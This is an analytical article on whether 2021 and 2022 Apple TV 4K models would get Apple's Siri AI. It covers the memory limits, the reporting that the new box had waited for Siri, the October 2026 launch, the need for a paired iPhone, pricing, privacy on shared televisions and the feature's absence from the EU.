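In August 2026 most reports tied Siri AI on Apple TV to an unannounced box, for two reasons. The box then on sale had an older chip than any iPhone that supports Apple Intelligence, and at most half the memory. Gurman had also been reporting for months that Apple was holding back a finished new model until the new Siri was ready. These were good reasons to expect a new box with Siri AI, but weaker reasons to think the older boxes would go without it. In October Apple said that the 2021 and 2022 models would get it too, as Charlton reported in *Older Apple TV 4K Models to Gain Apple Intelligence and Siri AI* (2026).

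### The chip and the memory

T3 made the simplest hardware argument, writing that the box then on sale "doesn't have a chipset capable of running it". It pointed to the age of the box, which had come out four years earlier, long before Apple Intelligence. That model has the A15 Bionic (Apple, 2022), a chip from the iPhone 13. The oldest iPhone chip that supports Apple Intelligence is the A17 Pro, two generations later.

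A chip's age alone is a poor guide to whether it can run Siri AI, though. Apple's June list of supported devices includes Macs with the M1, introduced in 2020, before the A15. In July, MacRumors' *Everything Coming in the 2026 Apple TV 4K* called the A17 Pro the oldest Apple chip that supports Apple Intelligence, but that is true only among iPhone chips. Zac Hall's phrase in 9to5Mac's *New Apple TV 4K*, "iPhone-class chip", was more exact.

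Memory explains the pattern better, since even the oldest M1 machines have at least 8 GB. On 19 August MacRumors reported that the 2022 Apple TV has 4 GB and that a new one with an A17 Pro or later chip would have at least 8 GB. It expected the extra memory to make some Apple Intelligence features possible, reportedly including Siri AI.

A language model needs a lot of memory because it writes an answer in small pieces, each about a word or part of a word, and the device has to read the model's parameters again for every piece. Fetching them from storage each time would be far too slow, so the device keeps them in working memory.

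Apple's smaller on-device model has 3 billion parameters. At two bytes each, a common size, they would fill 6 GB, which is more than the 2022 box's total memory. Developers can compress a model by storing each parameter less precisely. At half a byte each, the parameters would need 1.5 GB. That is still more than a third of the box's memory, which also has to hold tvOS, the streaming app, the video that is playing and the data the model keeps about what it has already read and written. In a box with 8 GB, the compressed model would take less than a fifth of the memory.

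The 2021 box was slower than the 2022 model, which Apple advertised at launch as having a processor up to 50% faster and graphics up to 30% faster than the previous generation's. Any minimum speed that ruled out the 2022 model would therefore have ruled out the 2021 box too.

Both boxes could run some AI features. In 2022 Apple advertised that its new box could analyse home security video on the device to pick out people, animals, cars and parcels. With tvOS 26, Apple TV could also caption FaceTime calls in several languages without sending the speech to a server. Recognising a parcel takes a much smaller model than holding a conversation, so these features don't show that the boxes could run Siri AI. A box with 4 GB of memory would probably have struggled to run Apple's language models while also playing a film, so the hardware argument was sound for models running on the box itself.

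### The finished box that waited for Siri

Gurman's reports were the other reason to expect a new box. According to MacRumors' *New Apple TV Waiting for Siri* (3 April 2026), he linked it to "new artificial intelligence features" that Apple had planned to release in the spring but postponed until September because it was still having trouble with Siri.

Apple had delayed another home product for the same reason. Bloomberg's *Apple Postpones Smart Home Display Launch as It Waits for New AI* (2026) reported on 9 March that Apple had first planned to launch a smart home display, code-named J490, in spring 2025, then moved the launch to March 2026, and had now moved it to later that year. The delay made sense because Siri was an integral part of the display's interface, whereas an Apple TV can stream films well with the old Siri.

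On 31 May, Gurman wrote that the hardware for the new Apple TV and HomePod mini "has been done for months" and that employees at Apple's headquarters were already using both, according to MacRumors' *New Apple TV and HomePod Mini Are 'Nearly Ready' to Launch* (2026). Three weeks later, after Apple had announced Siri AI, Bloomberg reported that the new devices would support it when they came out in the autumn, as Christoffel noted at the time.

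Most August articles drew on a 28 July report by Gurman, who again described the new Apple TV and HomePod mini as "nearly ready to launch". MacRumors' *New Apple TV and HomePod Mini Reportedly 'Nearly Ready to Launch'* (2026) relayed his claim that both would have faster processors that support Siri AI. MacTrast's *New Apple TV and HomePod Mini ‘Nearly Ready to Launch’* (2026) reported that his sources asked not to be named because the plans were private. The coverage of his report does not name the processor. The A17 Pro claim came from Perris's search of Apple's code a year earlier, and other outlets combined it with Gurman's claim.

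The Next Web's *Apple’s new smart home hardware has been finished for months* concluded that Apple's problem was software, not hardware. In April, a MacRumors reader had already asked why Apple didn't sell the finished box straight away and add the new Siri later. Another reader pointed out that Apple had done much the same with the iPhone 16 and 17.

Apple probably wanted Siri AI to sell the new box. If so, it also had a commercial reason to keep Siri AI off the older models, because a free update would give their owners less reason to buy a new one. The other rumoured improvements were modest for a device that mostly plays video. Hall wrote that Wi-Fi 7 "won’t transform ordinary video streaming", and one MacRumors reader who went through the list saw no reason to upgrade. This commercial argument for exclusivity is better than the one based on the chip, though it depends on a guess about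 how Apple would weigh new sales against keeping existing customers happy.

Gurman's claim that the new processor would support Siri AI also seems to imply that the old one did not, since there would otherwise be little point in mentioning it. By 14 August, Christoffel had gone further in 9to5Mac's *tvOS 27 could push you to upgrade to new Apple TV 4K*, writing that, according to reporting, new hardware "will be required to unlock the overhauled Siri". Gurman's claim, as MacRumors and MacTrast relayed it, was only that the next box would have Siri AI, not that the current one couldn't run it.

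### Did the box have to run the models itself?

The hardware argument rules out the Apple TV boxes on sale only if they have to run the models themselves, and Apple's June announcements had already given people reason to doubt that they would.

One reason was Private Cloud Compute, Apple's server system for heavier requests. According to Yanko Design's *Apple TV 4K Is Coming September 9*, Siri AI uses a Google Gemini model with 1.2 trillion parameters that runs on those servers, and Apple reportedly pays about a billion dollars a year for it. Even at half a byte per parameter, the model would need 600 GB of memory. Neither an A15 nor an A17 Pro could run it, so the chip in the box hardly matters for requests that go to this model.

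Yanko Design's description was too simple, because Siri AI also uses smaller models and other components on the device, such as the Spotlight index. With servers alone, an old Apple TV could not have done everything that Siri AI does on an iPhone.

The Apple Watch rule dealt with that difficulty, because the paired iPhone already has the models, the index and the owner's data. The same arrangement could work for an Apple TV, since it doesn't have to save battery power and is usually in a room where somebody has a phone.

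Rumours about the HomePod mini offered a further clue. Gizchina's *Apple Prepares to Launch New Apple TV and HomePod Mini This Autumn* expected the new speaker to have an S9 chip, and noted that the S9 cannot run Apple Intelligence locally. Yet Gurman reported in July that the new HomePod mini would support Siri AI. If both claims were right, Apple was about to bring Siri AI to a home device that could not run the models itself, and there was little reason to insist that an Apple TV needed an A17 Pro.

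The watch and the speaker do not show whether Apple TV would need new hardware, because Apple still set a minimum for the watch, and the speaker was a new HomePod mini. Apple could have set a minimum for Apple TV too. But a rule modelled on the watch would probably have included the 2022 box, because the A15 is a phone chip and the S9 is a watch chip. It was less clear whether the slower 2021 box would have qualified. Because a television is shared, Apple would also have had to decide whose phone the box should rely on.

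On the evidence available in August, the existing boxes probably could not run Siri AI on their own, but they might get it with help from a phone or a server. None of the August articles by T3, MacRumors, eWeek or 9to5Mac discussed that possibility. The reader's comment about borrowed processing under 9to5Mac's 26 August article came closest, but it was about the HomePod.

### Which outlets treated the question as settled?

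The outlets differed in how much certainty they drew from the same facts.

| Date in August 2026 | Outlet | On the boxes already on sale |
|---|---|---|
| 14 August | 9to5Mac | New hardware "will be required" for the new Siri |
| 18 August | 9to5Mac | "We don't know" whether any new features will reach them |
| After 18 August | T3 | Their chip cannot run Siri AI, but whether they will get it is "the only question that remains" |
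| 19 August | MacRumors | Siri AI "will likely be limited to the new Apple TV" |
| 19 August | eWeek | Whether current models will get it "remains unclear" |
| 26 August | 9to5Mac | Some AI support is possible but "seems less likely" |

Only the first of these articles treated the need for a new box as settled. Christoffel wrote all three of the 9to5Mac pieces, and within four days he went from saying a new box was required to saying he didn't know. The Siri entry he found in between doesn't explain the change, since it gave no information about older boxes. He was probably more careful when describing his own evidence than when summarising other people's.

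T3's position is hard to make sense of. If the chip couldn't run Siri AI, and that was the feature that mattered, the question in its headline already had an answer. T3 seems to have repeated the common view that the chip couldn't run Siri AI without being sure that this settled the question.

MacRumors hedged throughout. In April it wrote that the new Siri features "will likely require" more memory and a faster chip, and in July that they "may require" them. In August it used "likely" again, this time about which boxes would get Siri AI.

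eWeek's *Apple TV 4K Rumors Point to A17 Pro as Siri AI Clues* (2026) left the question more open than the other reports did, and it was right to do so. But it made the same assumption as the others, calling the processor in the next Apple TV "central to whether it can run the new Siri".

The difference mattered to anyone about to buy an Apple TV. In June Apple had raised the price of the 2022 box from $129 to $199, and of the version with more storage and an Ethernet port from $149 to $249. Hall advised readers to wait unless they needed a box immediately. Stuff, a British gadget magazine, also advised against buying one, but warned that Apple could still change or delay its plans. Waiting was sensible whether or not the older models would run Siri AI, since a better box was probably weeks away.

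Christoffel's article of 14 August suggested that the new model's exclusive AI features, together with the end of support for the two oldest boxes, could make it an ideal time to upgrade. The top comment, which 50 people liked, accused him of celebrating the loss of support for older models when a replacement cost $200. Owners of the HD and 2017 boxes had a reason to consider a new one, because tvOS 27 would not run on theirs. For owners of the 2021 and 2022 models, the case for upgrading depended largely on Siri AI being exclusive to the new model. Henderson (2026), T3's news editor, later asked in *Hold on, your existing Apple TV 4K is getting a Siri AI update too* whether these owners really needed to upgrade.

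### The expected September launch

T3 said the new box might appear within weeks, at Apple's event for the iPhone 18 Pro and iPhone Ultra, then expected on 9 September. Yanko Design put the same date in its headline and expected tvOS 27 to follow around 14 September. Christoffel wrote in late August that he expected to learn Apple's plans for its home products at the September event.

Others allowed more time. In July, MacRumors thought the box might arrive around the same time as the new iPhones. By 19 August, it expected an announcement in September or October, either at the iPhone event or at a later one. Hall gave the same two months. In July, Gurman wrote only "this fall".

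The case for a September launch was that Apple was holding the box for Siri AI, which was due that month with iOS 27. That made September the earliest sensible date, but Apple might have waited to hold a separate event for its home products, particularly with a new display to introduce. Past launches were no guide to the month either. By MacRumors' count, Apple had announced the four earlier tvOS boxes in September 2015, September 2017, April 2021 and October 2022.

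Apple had still not released the box on 13 September, when AppleInsider's *New Apple TV with Siri AI could launch at any time* (2026) predicted a release sometime in the autumn. On 30 September, according to MacRumors, Gurman named 13 October as the date for the Apple TV, the HomePod mini and the display, and Apple announced the new Apple TV that day.

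## Which Apple TV boxes got Siri AI, and what do the older ones need?

Apple gave Siri AI to three models of the Apple TV 4K: the 2021 and 2022 boxes and the fourth generation, which it announced on 13 October 2026 and put on sale on 13 November. The two older models got it through a software update released on the day of the launch. Their owners also need an iPhone or iPad that has Siri AI, and many people's phones are too old for that.

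### The fourth-generation box

The new model looks much like the 2022 one. It has an A19, the chip that first appeared in the iPhone 17, according to Christoffel's *New Apple TV 4K vs previous model* (2026). In its announcement, Apple (2026) said the processor is up to 50% faster than the previous generation's and the graphics are up to twice as fast. The chip also has a dedicated decoder for AV1, a video format that uses less bandwidth. *The Apple TV 4K Gets Siri AI, an A19 Chip* (Voorhees, 2026) also lists Wi-Fi 7 and Bluetooth 6.

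The main hardware change for Siri is a set of three far-field microphones, which can pick up a voice from across a room. Apple says the box filters out background sound well enough to recognise "Hey Siri" or "Siri" while something is playing. Viewers can therefore use Siri without the remote or a HomePod.

The microphones work best if the box is out in the open. Jewiss (2026), in *Apple TV 4K (2026) Review*, kept his on the shelf of an open TV stand, where it could pick up his voice from the sofa. Setup includes a test in which the user says a few phrases to Siri. Jewiss warned that the microphones might not work as well in a closed cabinet, so people who hide their electronics may lose the hands-free feature.

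Siri AI fills the screen when a viewer is looking for something to watch. In Apple's example, someone asks which Apple TV shows won Emmy Awards this year and gets poster art from the Apple TV app, along with suggestions such as "More award-winning comedies". During a show, answers appear in a small overlay. A viewer could ask where *Pluribus* was filmed or whether it is suitable for a 15-year-old. Siri AI can also use personal information to handle requests such as "Play the show Alinda recommended", but Apple says this requires an iPhone with Apple Intelligence.

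### The price before and after June

The new box costs $299 and comes in one version with 128 GB of storage and an Ethernet port. How expensive that is compared with the 2022 model depends on whether the comparison uses that model's prices from before or after Apple raised them in June 2026. Yanko Design reported that Apple blamed a shortage of memory chips.

| | 2022 model, 64 GB | 2022 model, 128 GB with Ethernet |
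|---|---|---|
| Price before June 2026 | $129 | $149 |
| Price from June 2026 | $199 | $249 |
| Extra cost of the new box, compared with the price before June | $170 (132%) | $150 (101%) |
| Extra cost of the new box, compared with the price from June | $100 (50%) | $50 (20%) |

Jewiss wrote that the new model costs more than double the one it replaces. That is true of the cheaper version at its original price, but he didn't mention the June price increase. What Hi-Fi?'s *I've tested Apple's new Apple TV 4K against the previous model* gave both comparisons. The new model costs $100 more than the cheapest version did when Apple discontinued it, and roughly twice what that version cost at launch. In Britain the price rose by £100, from £199 to £299.

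The 128 GB version is the closest match to the new box and cost $50 less just before the launch. But Apple no longer sells a cheaper version, so people who only want to stream films have to pay for storage they may not need. What Hi-Fi? noted that rival devices from Google and Amazon cost about half as much.

The day after the announcement, T3's Henderson asked whether owners of existing boxes needed to pay for the new one. T3 had argued in August that the chip in the 2022 model couldn't run Siri AI, but Henderson now reported that Apple had confirmed it for existing models too, in an update that would "bring them in line" with the new box. That phrase goes too far, since no update can add microphones. Still, someone who wants only Siri AI and already has a recent iPhone doesn't need to buy the new box.

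For people who did not yet own an Apple TV, the new model was the only real option by mid-November because shops had little stock of the older ones left, according to *Buying A $299 Apple TV 4K For Siri AI?* (Velasco, 2026).

### From tvOS 27.2 to tvOS 27.2.1

Apple's announcement mentioned the older boxes only briefly. *Siri AI coming to older Apple TV 4K models, here’s what’s compatible* (Christoffel, 2026) quoted the line, which describes Siri AI as a beta for the "Apple TV 4K (2nd generation or later)". Charlton and Henderson both reported that it would reach the older models with tvOS 27.2.

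Henderson also told readers they could install the test version of tvOS 27.2 immediately if they felt "brave enough", but it probably wouldn't have given them Siri AI. Apple released the finished version on 26 October, and its main addition was surround sound from four HomePods. Tsai (2026), in *tvOS 27.2*, quotes MacRumors' summary of the update and a later 9to5Mac report about the new box. Apple released a separate build for that box on 2 November. According to a user on X, this build switched on Siri AI, which had previously worked only in Apple's internal versions.

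The older boxes need tvOS 27.2.1 to run Siri AI. On 13 November, AppleInsider's *Siri AI is coming to Apple TV 4K, including models from 2021* (2026) reported that Apple had added them to its support article on Siri AI requirements. Velasco saw the same change that afternoon and wrote that Apple had given no date for the software update. The update came out within hours, and Hardy (2026), in *Update your Apple TV 4K now to add Siri AI*, called it a major upgrade for older boxes.

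Apple's notes for the update cover Siri AI, better search, personal context and the four-speaker sound system (Levytam, *tvOS 27.2.1 Release Notes*, 2026). Every box that runs tvOS 27 can install the update, according to MacRumors, quoted in Tsai's *tvOS 27.2.1* (2026).

The reason for the delay is unclear. Apple may have wanted the old and new boxes to get the feature on the same day, which they did. It may also have needed more time to make Siri AI work on the slower hardware.

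### The HomePod still had the old Siri

The HomePod did not get Siri AI in November. Apple released HomePod Software 27.2.1 alongside the Apple TV update, but iMagazine's *Aktualizacja tvOS i HomePod OS 27.2.1* (2026) noted that it does not turn on Siri AI. Even the HomePod mini 2, which Apple had announced with the new Apple TV, did not have it yet. The day after that announcement, MacRumors' *Which Apple Home Devices Get Siri AI, and When* (2026) noted some confusion about which home products would have Siri AI and when, since some would go on sale without it.

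There was only a hint that the full-sized HomePod might get Siri AI. MacRumors' *Will the Full-Sized HomePod Get Siri AI?* (2026) found that Apple's description of a product picture, written for people who can't see it, mentioned a "multi-colored Siri AI glow on top". MacRumors added that this could be a mistake.

This matters to some owners of older Apple TVs because they can use a HomePod to control the box without the remote. Until the HomePod gets Siri AI, it will presumably send spoken requests to the old assistant, even if the Apple TV has the new one.

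### What an older box needs

An older box can offer Siri AI only with a "Siri AI-enabled, paired device nearby", according to Apple's support page, as reported by Velasco. The Apple Watch has a similar rule. The table combines further setup conditions described by Charlton with those from Apple's announcement.

| Requirement | What it means |
|---|---|
| A supported box | Apple TV 4K from 2021 or 2022 |
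| The right software | tvOS 27.2.1 on the box, and the latest software on the iPhone or iPad |
| A capable iPhone or iPad | iPhone 15 Pro or 15 Pro Max, any iPhone 16 or later, or an iPad with Apple Intelligence |
| The right owner | The iPhone or iPad belongs to the home owner in Apple's Home app |
| The right settings | Siri AI is on and uses a supported language |
| The right place | The paired device is near the box, in a country where Siri AI is available on Apple TV |

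iTouch.hu's *tvOS 27.2.1* (2026) gives the iPhone 15 Pro as an example of a suitable phone. BGR's *Every Apple Device Compatible With Siri AI* has a fuller list, from which the ordinary iPhone 15 is missing, although it came out at the same time as the Pro. An owner who remembers only that the phone is "a 15" should therefore check the exact model.

The rule about the home owner could exclude some families even if another member has a new iPhone. In the Home app, the home owner is the person who set up the home and can invite others to share it. If a father set up the home years ago and still uses an old iPhone, his daughter's iPhone 17 would not meet the condition as Charlton reports it.

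The word "nearby" in Apple's wording suggests that the box keeps using the phone after the initial setup. If so, the people still at home may lose Siri AI when the home owner takes the phone to work. The box would presumably go back to the older Siri until the owner returned, but that isn't certain. A capable iPad that stays in the living room might keep Siri AI working, since Apple accepts either device.

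Siri AI has a stricter language requirement on Apple TV than it does generally. Mendes (2026) reported in *Siri AI launches in English this month, will add five languages* that Apple planned to add five languages besides English in October, but Apple's October announcement offered Siri AI on Apple TV only in English. Someone who uses Siri AI in another language on a phone may therefore have to switch to English for the television.

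### One box, two phones

Suppose a couple own a 2022 Apple TV 4K and one iPhone, an iPhone 14. They can install tvOS 27.2.1 on the box through Settings > System > Software Update, but they won't get Siri AI because their phone doesn't support Apple Intelligence, and no setting on the Apple TV can change that. They can still use the older Siri for short commands.

If they replace the phone with an iPhone 16, which is on Apple's list, the four-year-old box can offer Siri AI when the phone is in the room. They first have to install the latest software on the phone, turn on Siri AI in English, and make sure the phone belongs to the person set as the home owner in the Home app. They still have to press the button on the remote to speak to Siri AI, but they don't have to buy a new Apple TV.

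Keeping the iPhone 14 and buying the $299 box instead could easily have wasted the couple's money, because the new box may also need a newer phone.

### Does the new box need a phone as well?

Apple's statements leave it unclear whether Siri AI on the new box needs an iPhone or iPad. Where its October announcement describes what Siri AI can do, it ties only personal requests to an iPhone, such as playing a show that a friend recommended. A reader could easily conclude that everything else works without one. But Charlton, reporting the same day on what Apple had said, wrote that setting up Siri AI requires a capable iPhone or iPad. His article was mainly about the older boxes, but he made no exception for the new one.

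Apple's support page also suggests that the new box needs a paired device nearby. As Velasco describes it, the page sets the same conditions for everyone with "at least the 2nd generation" of the Apple TV 4K, which includes the fourth.

The support page may not describe the new box exactly. It gives tvOS 27.2.1 as the minimum, but TechRadar published its review of Siri AI on the new box on 12 November, the day before that version came out. Unless Apple gave reviewers an early copy, the new box could run Siri AI on the earlier build. Apple may have written one simple rule for all three models, in which case the rule about a paired device could also be too broad.

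Apple applied a narrower rule to the HomeView, the smart display it announced on the same day. The HomeView has an A18 chip and built-in Apple Intelligence, but MacRumors' *HomeView Needs an iPhone or iPad for Some AI Features* (2026) reported that it still relies on a paired iPhone or iPad for several features, including any Siri request that involves personal context. The new Apple TV has a more recent chip than the HomeView, so Apple could have treated it the same way.

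Until Apple clarifies this, it is safer to assume that the new box needs a capable iPhone or iPad for Siri AI. The support page and the setup conditions Charlton reported both indicate that it does, and only Apple's description of the features suggests otherwise. Either way, a buyer without such a device will miss the personal features.

### Where the requests go

Apple did not explain in its October announcement where Siri AI requests on Apple TV are processed. Apple's models generally run partly on the device and partly on Private Cloud Compute, but with Apple TV, "the device" could mean either the box or a nearby phone.

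The older boxes probably rely on other hardware for most of the work, since the 2022 model has little memory for running AI models. Apple requires a nearby device with Siri AI, which makes most sense if that device does some of the processing or passes requests on to the servers.

Personal requests almost certainly involve the phone. To play the show that Alinda recommended, Siri AI has to find her message, and Apple has said that the index for such searches works entirely on the device that holds it. The iPhone can look up the title, and the box can then play it. A question about where a series was filmed has to involve a server because it needs current information from the web.

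It is harder to tell whether the new box runs Apple's on-device models. The A19 can run them in an iPhone 17, and AppleInsider had found references to them in the test version of tvOS 27.2, but those references don't establish that the models run on the box. Apple could also have decided to handle all three boxes the same way, which would be simpler to maintain.

### Is Siri AI better on the new box?

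TechRadar and What Hi-Fi? both published their reviews on 12 November, before the older boxes had Siri AI, so neither could compare the assistant on the two generations. Velasco also noted that Apple had given no information about any differences. The known differences are mostly in how people speak to the box and in what else it can do.

| | 2021 and 2022 boxes | 2026 box |
|---|---|---|
| Siri AI | Yes, as a beta | Yes, as a beta |
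| Built-in microphones for hands-free use | No | Yes |
| Paired iPhone or iPad | Required | Required for personal requests, probably for everything |
| Surround sound from four HomePods | No | Yes |

TechRadar's *I reviewed the new Apple TV 4K (4th Gen)* was the harshest about Siri AI. Matt Bolton, who had used Apple's boxes for 14 years, tested the new one for ten days. He found the assistant "inconsistent and not smart enough even at its best" and thought it did little to justify the price. What Hi-Fi? was more positive, listing "broadly useful hands-free operation" among the reasons to buy.

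The two verdicts are fairly easy to reconcile because they address different things. Bolton criticised the quality of the assistant, which is probably the same on the older boxes, especially if a phone or a server does most of the processing. What Hi-Fi? praised hands-free use, which the older boxes lack. On this evidence, the update gave existing owners the less impressive part of the new experience. The update was free, though, and Apple can improve the beta over time.

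Other reviewers also focused on the price. AppleInsider's *Apple TV 4K (2026) review* (2026) called it "eye-watering" and hard to justify. Hardy's *Why new Apple TV 4K is worth its hefty price [Review]* (2026) takes the opposite view in its title and counts a smarter Siri, speed and sound among the box's advantages.

When Jewiss published his review on 4 December, the older boxes had had Siri AI for three weeks. He had replaced his own 2022 model with the new one and still considered it the best streaming box on sale, but at $299 he no longer found it easy to recommend to everyone. He pointed out that the older models also have Siri AI and work with the new remote, which an iPhone can help to find. He called four-speaker sound the only exclusive feature, overlooking the microphones he had praised in the same review.

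The journalist Steven Aquino, whom Tsai quotes, liked the new design's white text on a black background and found it easy to read on his 77-inch television. The design is part of the software, so owners of older boxes probably see much the same thing.

### Personal data on a shared television

If a shared television relies on the home owner's iPhone, anyone with the remote, including a guest, could in principle ask about the owner's messages and see the answer on the screen.

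Apple had a partial solution for this before Siri AI. Its Apple TV user guide describes Recognize My Voice, a feature that tells users apart by their speech and supports up to six profiles. Each person sets up voice recognition on an iPhone or iPad, then turns the feature on for their own profile on the Apple TV. The guide also refers users to Personal Requests, a setting Apple offers on the HomePod so that a shared speaker can use information from someone's phone.

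Siri AI could use the same system to determine whose data it may search. If a child asked for the show that Alinda recommended, the box would recognise that the voice doesn't belong to the parent who got the message. But the guide predates Siri AI, and Apple's October announcement doesn't cover this situation. It is also unclear whether each person needs a capable iPhone for their personal requests, or whether the home owner's is enough.

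Voice recognition would not fully protect privacy, because everyone in the room can still see the answer when the right person asks. A family that worries about this would do best to keep personal requests off the television and use Siri AI there for films and general questions.

The new box has microphones that have to listen for "Hey Siri". TechRadar listed them among the reasons to avoid it and expected them to put some people off. An older box takes requests only when someone presses the button on the remote or uses another Apple device, such as AirPods. The older hardware is the better choice for people who dislike having microphones in the living room.

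### Apple TV owners in the European Union

Siri AI was not available in the European Union when it launched on Apple TV. Apple's October list has eight countries: the United States, Australia, Canada, India, New Zealand, Singapore, South Africa and the United Kingdom. Language alone doesn't explain the EU's absence, since English-speaking Ireland is missing too.

The exclusion follows Apple's announcement in June that it would not ship Siri AI in the EU with iOS 27 and iPadOS 27 because of the Digital Markets Act, an EU law that requires the largest technology companies to open their platforms to competitors. That announcement did not mention tvOS.

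Apple's June decision to keep Siri AI off iPhones and iPads in the EU also affects older Apple TVs, which need a paired iPhone or iPad with Siri AI switched on. Even if Apple added Ireland to its list for Apple TV, an Irish owner of a 2022 box couldn't use Siri AI on it until Apple brought the feature to iPhones or iPads in the EU or dropped the pairing requirement.

Owners in the EU could easily misunderstand the November update. iMagazine in Poland and iTouch.hu in Hungary both said in their headlines or summaries that tvOS 27.2.1 brought Siri AI to older boxes. Readers in either country can install the update, but under Apple's October terms they would not get the assistant.

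The new box is a riskier purchase for the same reason. According to Voorhees, Apple took orders for it in the United States and 29 other countries, so it was on sale in at least 22 countries where Siri AI was not available on Apple TV at launch. Buyers there get the faster chip and four-speaker sound but not Siri AI, which Apple put in the headline of its announcement.
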